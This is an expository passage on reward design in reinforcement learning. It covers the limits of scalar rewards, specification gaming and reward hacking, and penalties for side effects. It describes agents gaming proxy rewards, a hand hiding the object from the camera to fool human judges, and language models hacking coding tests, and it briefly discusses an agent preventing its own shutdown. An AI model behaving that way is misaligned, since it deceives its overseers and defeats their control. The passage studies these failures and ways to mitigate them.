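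A single reward signal cannot express the worst-case rule that Ana and Ben chose, except where one objective always has the lowest score. It also cannot express strict priorities or thresholds, apart from trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

"Never risk the glass to save time" is a strict priority. Even if breaking the glass loses a million points, a shortcut that raises the risk of breaking it by one in a hundred million lowers the expected score by only 0.01 points. If each second saved earns 0.1 points, an agent that takes the shortcut to save one second comes out ahead. Most owners would take that shortcut too, so a very large weight is often close enough to what people mean by a strict priority.

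Thresholds are harder to express. Suppose the owner wants the glass as quickly as possible, but with breakages on at most 5 per cent of trips on average. On an ordinary day, when the short route breaks one glass in ten and the safe route none, the fastest permitted policy takes the short route on half of all trips. But a robot maximising a single reward always takes the short route if the breakage penalty is below 20, and never if it is above 20. At exactly 20, all mixtures of the two routes score equally, including always taking the short route, which breaks a glass on 10 per cent of trips. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses a two-state example to make the same point: even the ideal exchange rate between two rewards does not determine the right policy. He adds that randomised policies are hard to justify to users, who may reasonably ask why the robot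 took the risky route today. Some algorithms do enforce such limits directly.

Common sense often involves priorities that change with the situation. A sensible helper carries a glass slowly, but drops it to catch a falling child. The fixed weights in the theorem can accommodate this if the designer defines separate features for ordinary moments and emergencies. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which argues that scalar rewards are not sufficient, accepts that including the context in the state can account for weights that depend on it. The designer still has to anticipate each context and make sure the robot can detect it. Priorities that depend on earlier events are harder to express, because the current state may not record those events. For example, the robot might need to help Ben now because Ana has had it all morning.

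### Risk over a whole episode

People who ask for caution often want to avoid bad outcomes even if that lowers the average. Skalse and Abate give the example of one policy that reliably earns a reward of 5 and another that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble averages 5.5, so standard training selects it, although many people would choose the sure 5.

Economists model this preference by applying a function that flattens out as the payoff grows. With a square root, the sure 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. The designer would therefore like a new reward whose return is the square root of the old return, but Skalse and Abate prove that such a reward does not exist in general. Suppose two Markovian rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5. Then one return equals the other times a positive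 constant, plus a second constant, so the same gambles are worth taking under both rewards.

Sequences made up of only two kinds of step show why. By choosing when to take each kind, an agent can divide the total discounted weight between them in any proportion, much as a string of zeros and ones can represent any fraction in binary. Two rewards that rank all these sequences in the same order can therefore barely differ. More simply, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected, but a Markovian reward does not depend on that total.

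Despite the theorem, the designer can make the robot take the sure 5 if each of the three payoffs arrives in its own final state. Lowering the 11 to 9 reduces the gamble's average to 4.5, which is less than 5. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such a change can work when the environment allows only certain sequences. But the designer has to know the environment in detail, and the adjusted reward may encourage unintended behavior elsewhere.

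### Being able to go back

Caution can also mean keeping one's options open. "You should always be able to return to the start" requires only that the robot could return, whether or not it does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for claims about what is possible or necessary. They represent these tasks with a reward that takes the rules of the environment as an extra input, alongside the state and action.

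In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can do the same job. If the kitchen door locks behind the robot, the designer subtracts points for going through it. In another house, the kitchen door may be harmless and the cellar door may lock. The same action in the same state then needs a different reward, so no single reward function works in both houses. Skalse and Abate conclude that no ordinary reward expresses a modal task in all environments, unless the task does not actually depend on the environment. This follows almost directly from their definitions, so the result matters only to the extent that one reward must work in many environments. This requirement is common, because designers often train robots in simulation and use them elsewhere. Abel and colleagues found the same difficulty for other tasks, where each of several environments may have a suitable reward but no single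 reward suits them all.

Skalse and Abate sketch a remedy but do not build or test it. While learning its main task, the agent would also learn how well it could get back to the start from each state, and its ordinary reward would shrink to zero in any state from which it could not return.

### When one number is enough

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what a person's preferences must be like for this to be true. The paper starts with preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the person always prefers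 the histories it produces. Under these assumptions, a Markovian reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good | Having no view on how privacy compares with safety |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | A household vote that goes round in a circle |
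| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one does not change which is better | A limit on average breakages |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one | A strict priority for the glass |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor | Using the same signal in every room |

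The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that some function *u* assigns a value to every history and that the person prefers the gamble with the higher average value. The fifth lets the designer build that value up one step at a time. If an event *t* comes before a history *h*, then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

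Here *r* is the Markovian reward, and the discount factor γ may vary with the event. This formula cannot express the rule about beeps and lights. A beep is better than a light after a beep in the first room but worse than a light after a light there, and no discount factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference.

The limit on breakages violates the independence axiom. In a direct choice between the two routes, the owner prefers the safe one because the short one exceeds the 5 per cent limit. Suppose instead that a coin toss sends the robot along the safe route half the time, and the owner's choice applies only to the other half. Choosing the short route then meets the limit exactly and saves time, so the owner now prefers it.

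Bowling and colleagues only state which preferences the reward hypothesis covers, without treating this case as evidence against the hypothesis or as evidence that the owner's preference is irrational. In response to evidence that people often choose irrationally, they distinguish a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. But people often deliberately state goals as limits on average risk, and a designer cannot dismiss such a limit just because it violates independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that a designer who accepts the conditions can encode only goals in which all values are comparable on a common scale.

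A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three housemates rank a robot's safe, quick and quiet routes. The first ranks them safe, quick, quiet; the second quick, quiet, safe; and the third quiet, safe, quick. A majority then prefers safe to quick, quick to quiet, and quiet to safe. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows why no scalar reward can fit such a cycle. The three differences in reward around the cycle must add up to zero, but to match the majority preferences, all three would have to be positive.

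### Adding memory to the state

The standard reply to many of these examples is that the designer chose too small a state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should be rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. If the state records whether a request is unfilled, the reward becomes Markovian. Similarly, if the state records the first signal, a Markovian reward can make the robot keep using it.

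Memory also makes risk aversion possible. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If its designer dislikes variation strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if it remembers the first number. More generally, *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that adding the reward collected so far to the state gives a Markov process again. Without discounting, if *z* is the running total and *f* is the square root, the designer can pay the agent at each step

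$$f(z + r) - f(z)$$

The intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and the agent's return is the square root of its total. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) challenges a claim by David Silver and colleagues that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse preferences. For this kind of risk aversion, the claim is correct if the state includes the running total; otherwise, Skalse and Abate's theorem applies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a similar extension of the state for goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

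Bowling and colleagues show that if an agent remembers its whole history, a reward can express any preference that meets the first four conditions. The reward for each step is the change in the value of the whole history. Keeping the whole history is rarely practical. A robot with ten states and four actions has 40 possible state-action pairs at each step, and so more than 100 million possible histories of five steps. It would repeat almost none of them, so it would have little to learn from.

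A designer who knows what matters can store much less. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) combines objectives with different discount factors by storing only one extra number per objective. A reward machine, described in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), tracks a task's progress with a small set of internal states, such as "coffee requested" and "coffee delivered". Some rewards written by language models similarly store the previous subtask. Reward machines can distinguish only histories that fit a finite set of patterns, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that they cannot express requirements over infinite sequences, such as returning to the charger infinitely often.

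A Markovian reward cannot express the 5 per cent limit, however much memory the state includes. The glass either breaks or survives on any single trip, but the limit applies to the average over all the trips a policy might produce. The robot also cannot tell from a record of the past whether a door it has never tried would lock behind it. The designer could add "can still return to the start" to the state, but the system would then need a way to work out whether that is true in each new house. Memory does not resolve the housemates' circular vote either.

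Other ways of specifying objectives can handle some of these cases, but Subramani and colleagues found no general replacement among the 17 they compared. Reward machines, rewards averaged over unlimited time, and a temporal logic for statements such as "always" and "eventually" can each express a task that the other two cannot. The most expressive methods can express everything the less expressive ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of those methods is practical to optimise in general.

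## How training exploits a flawed reward

Training favours whatever behaviour scores best on the proxy reward, even when it doesn't do what the designer intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their article for the AI company DeepMind draws on a list of about 60 examples.

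In one case, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. That face is one block above the table when the red block sits on the blue one, but it is about as high when the red block lies upside down on the table. Turning the block over is much easier than picking it up and placing it, so the agent learned to turn it over.

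Another agent steered a boat in the racing game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, and they also gave it points for hitting green blocks along the course to help it learn. It could hit the same blocks repeatedly, so it went in circles collecting points instead of racing. Like Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist, it had found a loop with a positive reward, which a potential-based bonus would have ruled out.

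An agent can also exploit a reward that depends on human judgment. In a grasping task, people watched a simulated hand and judged whether it was holding an object. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification for such cases because the learning algorithm worked correctly each time. The same kind of search also finds solutions that people admire, such as the surprising 37th move that helped AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the researchers know of no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. They also count the training environment as part of the specification. For example, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. The damage from simulator errors can grow quickly when an agent plans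 further ahead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a simple limit on how badly such an error can misrank two policies, and that limit rises a hundredfold when the discount factor γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99.

Some researchers use "reward hacking" more narrowly than "specification gaming". *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), for example, uses the term only for exploits of the reward or of how it is measured.

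### Omissions, wrong weights and faulty measurements

A robot that knocks over a vase to save a second exploits an omission, because its reward has no term for vases. A robot that breaks one glass in ten because the penalty for a breakage is only 5 points exploits a wrong weight. The Lego reward includes a term for stacking, and its weight may be sensible, but the term uses the height of a face, which is a poor measure of whether one block is on top of another.

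Each fault needs a different fix. The designer can add a term for the vase or raise the penalty for the glass, but raising the reward for height would only strengthen the incentive to turn the block over, so she has to measure something else. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

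### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can rule such failures out. They write the intended objective as a second reward function, the true reward, and compare it with the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

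Here *J* is a policy's expected return. If no such policies exist, the pair of rewards is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return. The two rewards may still differ, because two policies can have equal returns under one reward and unequal returns under the other.

For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the designer simplifies the reward to a proxy that leaves out the kitchen, the robot still never scores higher for cleaning fewer rooms, because the omission lowers a score by at most 1, the value of one room. If the designer leaves out the bedroom as well, the proxy becomes hackable: cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

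Rounding the weights can have the same effect. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, by 2 to 1, while the owner prefers the kitchen, by 3 to 2.5.

Even the safe simplification, the proxy that drops only the kitchen, fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, scores 1.5 on the true reward but only 0.5 on the proxy, so the worse robot gets the higher proxy score.

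Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the best and worst policies are the same under both rewards, but some other policy lies 60 per cent of the way from worst to best on the true reward and 40 per cent of the way on the proxy. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between the best and the worst lies at 50 per cent on both, so it scores higher than the other policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Such reversals are ruled out only if every policy lies at the same point on both scales, in which case the rankings are identical.

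A geometric proof gives the same conclusion for policies without memory. It applies to any set of policies that contains some policy together with all small variations of it. A designer therefore can't avoid this result by considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every finite list and every true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true reward's ranking nor treats all the policies as equal. Their proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies on the list are about to swap places. At that moment they tie, and the reward has merged two policies without reversing any pair. The proxy may have to separate policies that the true reward treats as equal, so it is not always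 a simpler version of the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the proof, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line, because any reward then ranks them in order along the line, in reverse order, or all equal. Neither result identifies a safe proxy for a designer who can't write down the true reward, and many training algorithms search among stochastic policies rather than a finite list.

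Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict, since a single pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order makes a proxy hackable. One reversed pair was also enough to fail Skalse and Abate's test of whether a reward expresses a task. They also point out that a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return is usually harmless, since an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. Still, the theorem implies that a reward for a narrow task, such as fetching a drink, is nearly always a hackable proxy for the owner's broader values, so designers can't assume the two will never conflict.

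### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether training finds these reversals. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulators and trained agents of different abilities on them. The simulators cover road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts flaws in proxy rewards into three types. In a misweighting, the proxy measures the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. In a wrong ontology, it uses a different quantity for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In a wrong scope, it measures the right quantity over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets. The paper has no separate type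 for omissions, and it classifies leaving out political cost as a wrong ontology.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward fell as ability rose | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
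| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health cost too small | Weight | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontology | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Ontology | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweightings did harm, compared with four of the five other flaws. But nine cases are too few to show that misweighting is safer than the rest.

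The main measure of ability was the size of the agent's neural network, which the researchers varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In one traffic task, the agent controls a few cars that join a highway full of simulated human drivers. The true reward increases as commutes get shorter, while the proxy increases with average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The many cars on the highway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the cars stopped on the ramp made the average commute much longer.

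Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition, a term they borrow from physics. These transitions mean that a designer can't rely on tests of weaker agents, since someone who had tested only the small networks would have seen a proxy that worked.

Other kinds of ability had similar effects. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward, then lowered it. In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More frequent COVID testing, which gives the agent better information, also reduced the true reward slightly.

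Some of these failures depend on what counts as the true reward. In the COVID task, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored badly because the true reward includes a political penalty for restricting people before there are visible signs of infection. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, their treatment cost more overall, which is a failure only for a patient who puts cost first.

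Checking whether a proxy correlates with the true reward may not reveal that the proxy is bad. Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the two in most of the environments they tested, even where agents exploited the proxy. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents at the very start of training, but still high.

They also tried to detect exploitative policies without access to the true reward, by comparing each policy's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. None of their three detectors worked on every task. The best detector for the COVID task gave a bad policy a higher warning score than a good one in 88 per cent of comparisons, but did so in only 57 per cent on one of the traffic tasks. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

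### Why the true reward rises and then falls

The pattern in Riverraid is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why a proxy can work well early in training and badly later.

Suppose a robot has ten units of effort to divide between speed and gentleness. Its owner's true reward is speed plus twice the gentleness, but the designer has swapped the weights, so the proxy reward is twice the speed plus gentleness. The untrained robot puts two units into each and wastes the other six.

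| Stage of training | Speed | Gentleness | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| No effort wasted | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first, the robot can become both faster and gentler by wasting less effort. Training raises speed twice as fast as gentleness because that raises the proxy fastest, and the true reward rises too. Once the robot uses all its effort, it can gain speed only by giving up gentleness. Each unit of gentleness it trades for speed raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1.

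A real policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Inside the polytope, training can move straight in the proxy reward's direction, which also increases the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. The path turns again at each further face it reaches. The smaller the angle between the two rewards, the less likely any of these turns is to reduce the true reward.

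Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. This figure depends on the environments and on the use of random rewards, so it is a poor estimate of how often a proxy chosen by a person would fail.

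The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose the designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop at policy π_i when the next step would gain too little proxy reward for the distance it moves:

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

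Here η_i is the list of action frequencies for policy π_i, and the double bars denote length. (In the full version, the length of the reward counts only the part that can affect how policies rank.) For the robot, the two rewards are 37 degrees apart, so the right-hand side is about 1.34. The first phase gains 2.24 points of proxy reward per unit of distance and the second gains 0.71. The rule therefore stops training at a speed of 6 and a gentleness of 4, just before the true reward begins to fall.

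This protects the designer against every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, including many that would have kept rising. If the owner had cared only about speed, which is 27 degrees from the proxy, stopping there would give her a true reward of 6 instead of 10. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The designer also has to know θ, and if she underestimates it, the guarantee no longer holds. Stopping early also doesn't produce the best policy. A robot that put all its effort into gentleness would earn a true reward of 20, but training on this proxy never comes close to that policy.

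### Staying close to a known policy

The proxy for speed and gentleness is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. But the fully trained robot has a true reward of 10, up from 6 at the start, so a designer might reasonably call the proxy useful. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition that allows for this, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes that definition as less strict.

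One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is acceptable if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under that policy, even if it is completely wrong elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For example, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes while people drive normally, because faster traffic usually gets everyone home sooner. But human drivers almost never park on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation doesn't reflect what happens if they do.

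The definition suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the agent for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues train it to maximise

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}$$

The occupancy measure μ records how often each combination of state and action occurs under a policy, and σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's frequencies differ from the base policy's. The penalty shrinks as the correlation improves, with a multiplier of 0.87σ at *r* = 0.5 and 0.44σ at *r* = 0.9. If the agent avoids situations that never occur under the base policy, any policy whose gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty provably beats the base policy on the true reward.

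Developers of language models commonly penalise differences in the choice of actions instead, measured by the KL divergence. In tasks with many steps, this penalty can miss harmful changes in behaviour. An agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time hardly differs from the base policy in any one decision, but over many hours the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared divergence also reacts more strongly to rare situations. If the agent visits a rare situation 100 times as often as the base policy does, each visit contributes 99 to the average that defines the chi-squared divergence, but only about 4.6 to the average that defines the KL divergence.

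Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on tasks based on Pan and colleagues' simulators and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the tomato task, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the plants appear to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Both penalised columns use chi-squared penalties, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

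| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in all four tasks. With the penalty on visits, training improved on the base policy in every task. For COVID the improvement was small compared with what training on the true reward achieved, because an agent that has to stay near a mediocre policy can't become much better than it. In a fifth test, where a language model trained on a learned reward model, the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the usual KL penalty, 16.94 to 16.81.

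These are best-case results, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who doesn't have the true reward can't choose the strength this way. Researchers also decide which reward counts as "true". In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated health risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse.

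In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst reward function that still has correlation *r* with the proxy. Their policies did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues under worst-case rewards and remained competitive on the true reward. They also found that the earlier method still let agents visit situations the base policy never reached, partly because the network that estimates visits had not trained long enough. The designer still has to choose *r*, which she can estimate only roughly. Liu and colleagues chose the values that gave the best worst-case return, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across tasks.

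### Ability and exploitation in newer agents

Pan and colleagues' agents learned only from the reward, so they used any extra ability to raise the proxy. A language model can also read a description of the task, and greater ability may help it work out what the designer meant. In *SpecBench* (2026), strong and weak coding models both passed nearly all the tests they could see, but the stronger models did better on hidden tests of the same software, so their gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller, though never zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports no significant trend in reward hacking over time, and a decline among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but leaves open the possibility that hacking has moved to harder tasks.

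By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a coding environment in which hacking appears only above a certain model size. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), further reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and a hidden one that measured safety, for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not close the gap, because the models were already good enough to settle on a rewarding strategy before they found a safer one.

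## Formulas for caution

A designer who learns that her robot breaks vases can add a penalty for breaking them, but she will probably discover the next omission in the same way. Researchers have therefore tried to define caution once, with a formula that works for any task. Some formulas penalise changes to the world, some limit the risk of bad outcomes, and some make the agent treat the reward it was given as possibly wrong. Each formula rules out careless behaviour that an ordinary reward permits, but an agent can satisfy each one without being careful.

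### Penalising side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only the first is avoidable. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much its owner wanted it, so the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

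$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

The baseline *s′* is an imagined state of the world to compare with the real one, *d* measures how far the two differ, and β weights the penalty. A good β is large enough that the agent walks around the vase but small enough that it still breaks the eggs.

Their measure, relative reachability, counts lost options. The reachability *R(x; y)* is 1 if the agent is already in state *y*, shrinks with every step it needs to get there from *x*, and is 0 if it can never get there. If the world is now in state *s* and has *N* possible states, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all of them:

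$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(s'; y) - R(s; y)\big)$$

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible act received the maximum penalty, so a robot that had broken one vase had no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability improves on this, but the added penalty shrinks quickly with each vase. In a room where only the vases can change, and ignoring how long each change takes, breaking one vase rules out the half of all states in which it is whole, so *d* is 0.5. Breaking a second raises *d* to 0.75, but the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this, but the weights would have to come from people.

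Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost options by goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one, the agent learns *Q_i(s, a)*, the best return it could still earn on that goal after taking action *a*. It then trains on

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

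where ∅ means doing nothing. Turner and colleagues call this attainable utility preservation. If an action hardly changes what the agent could achieve on many arbitrary goals, it probably hasn't ruled out the designer's real goal either. The formula penalises gains as well as losses, because an agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps its goals achievable, and a penalty on losses alone would let it do so. But this means that a robot can lose reward for repairing a lamp as well as for breaking one.

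### Interference and offsetting

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent with this baseline therefore has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, although its task is only to reach a goal square. Stopping a change that the agent didn't cause is called interference.

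A second option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that imagined world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the imagined world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the agent loses 1 point for each step of deviation, rescuing the vase with 18 steps left and keeping it safe leaves it with 32 points. If it collects the 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt, the two worlds differ for only five steps and it ends with 45. Undoing a useful result to restore the baseline is called offsetting.

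Turner and colleagues use a stepwise baseline to avoid offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. But this baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and when it does break, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent isn't penalized. The usual remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction after both the action and doing nothing, then compare the results.

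This remedy also has a gap, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a robot that has to leave a house. If the robot leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot incurs the penalty for this future breakage when it opens the door, which it has to do to get out. From then on, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. A baseline that runs from the start, when the vase was safe, does give it a reason to close the door.

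But the same baseline encouraged the other agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both bring the world closer to what would have happened without the agent, and we need a preference about vases to tell which action is right. The LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) treats this as a trade-off between baselines.

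Doing nothing can also be a bad default. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will soon crash. Krakovna et al. (2018) point out that a stepwise penalty would then ignore coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) adds that the agent may conclude that the least disruptive action is to let go of the wheel. "Follow the road" would be a better default, but it applies only to driving.

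### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation on five small grids. In the first, the agent has to get past a crate without wedging it in a corner. In the second, it has to avoid bumping into a person. In the third, it should leave its off-switch alone, even though it will be shut down before it reaches the goal. The fourth uses a vase on a conveyor belt to test for offsetting, and the fifth tests whether the agent stops a pallet that is moving toward a person.

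| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Offsetting | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Same, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
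| Same, penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Changing one design choice made the method fail a test. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains. The agent that passed all five had a perfect model of its environment and could simulate the delayed effects of its actions, but a version without a model failed the off-switch test.

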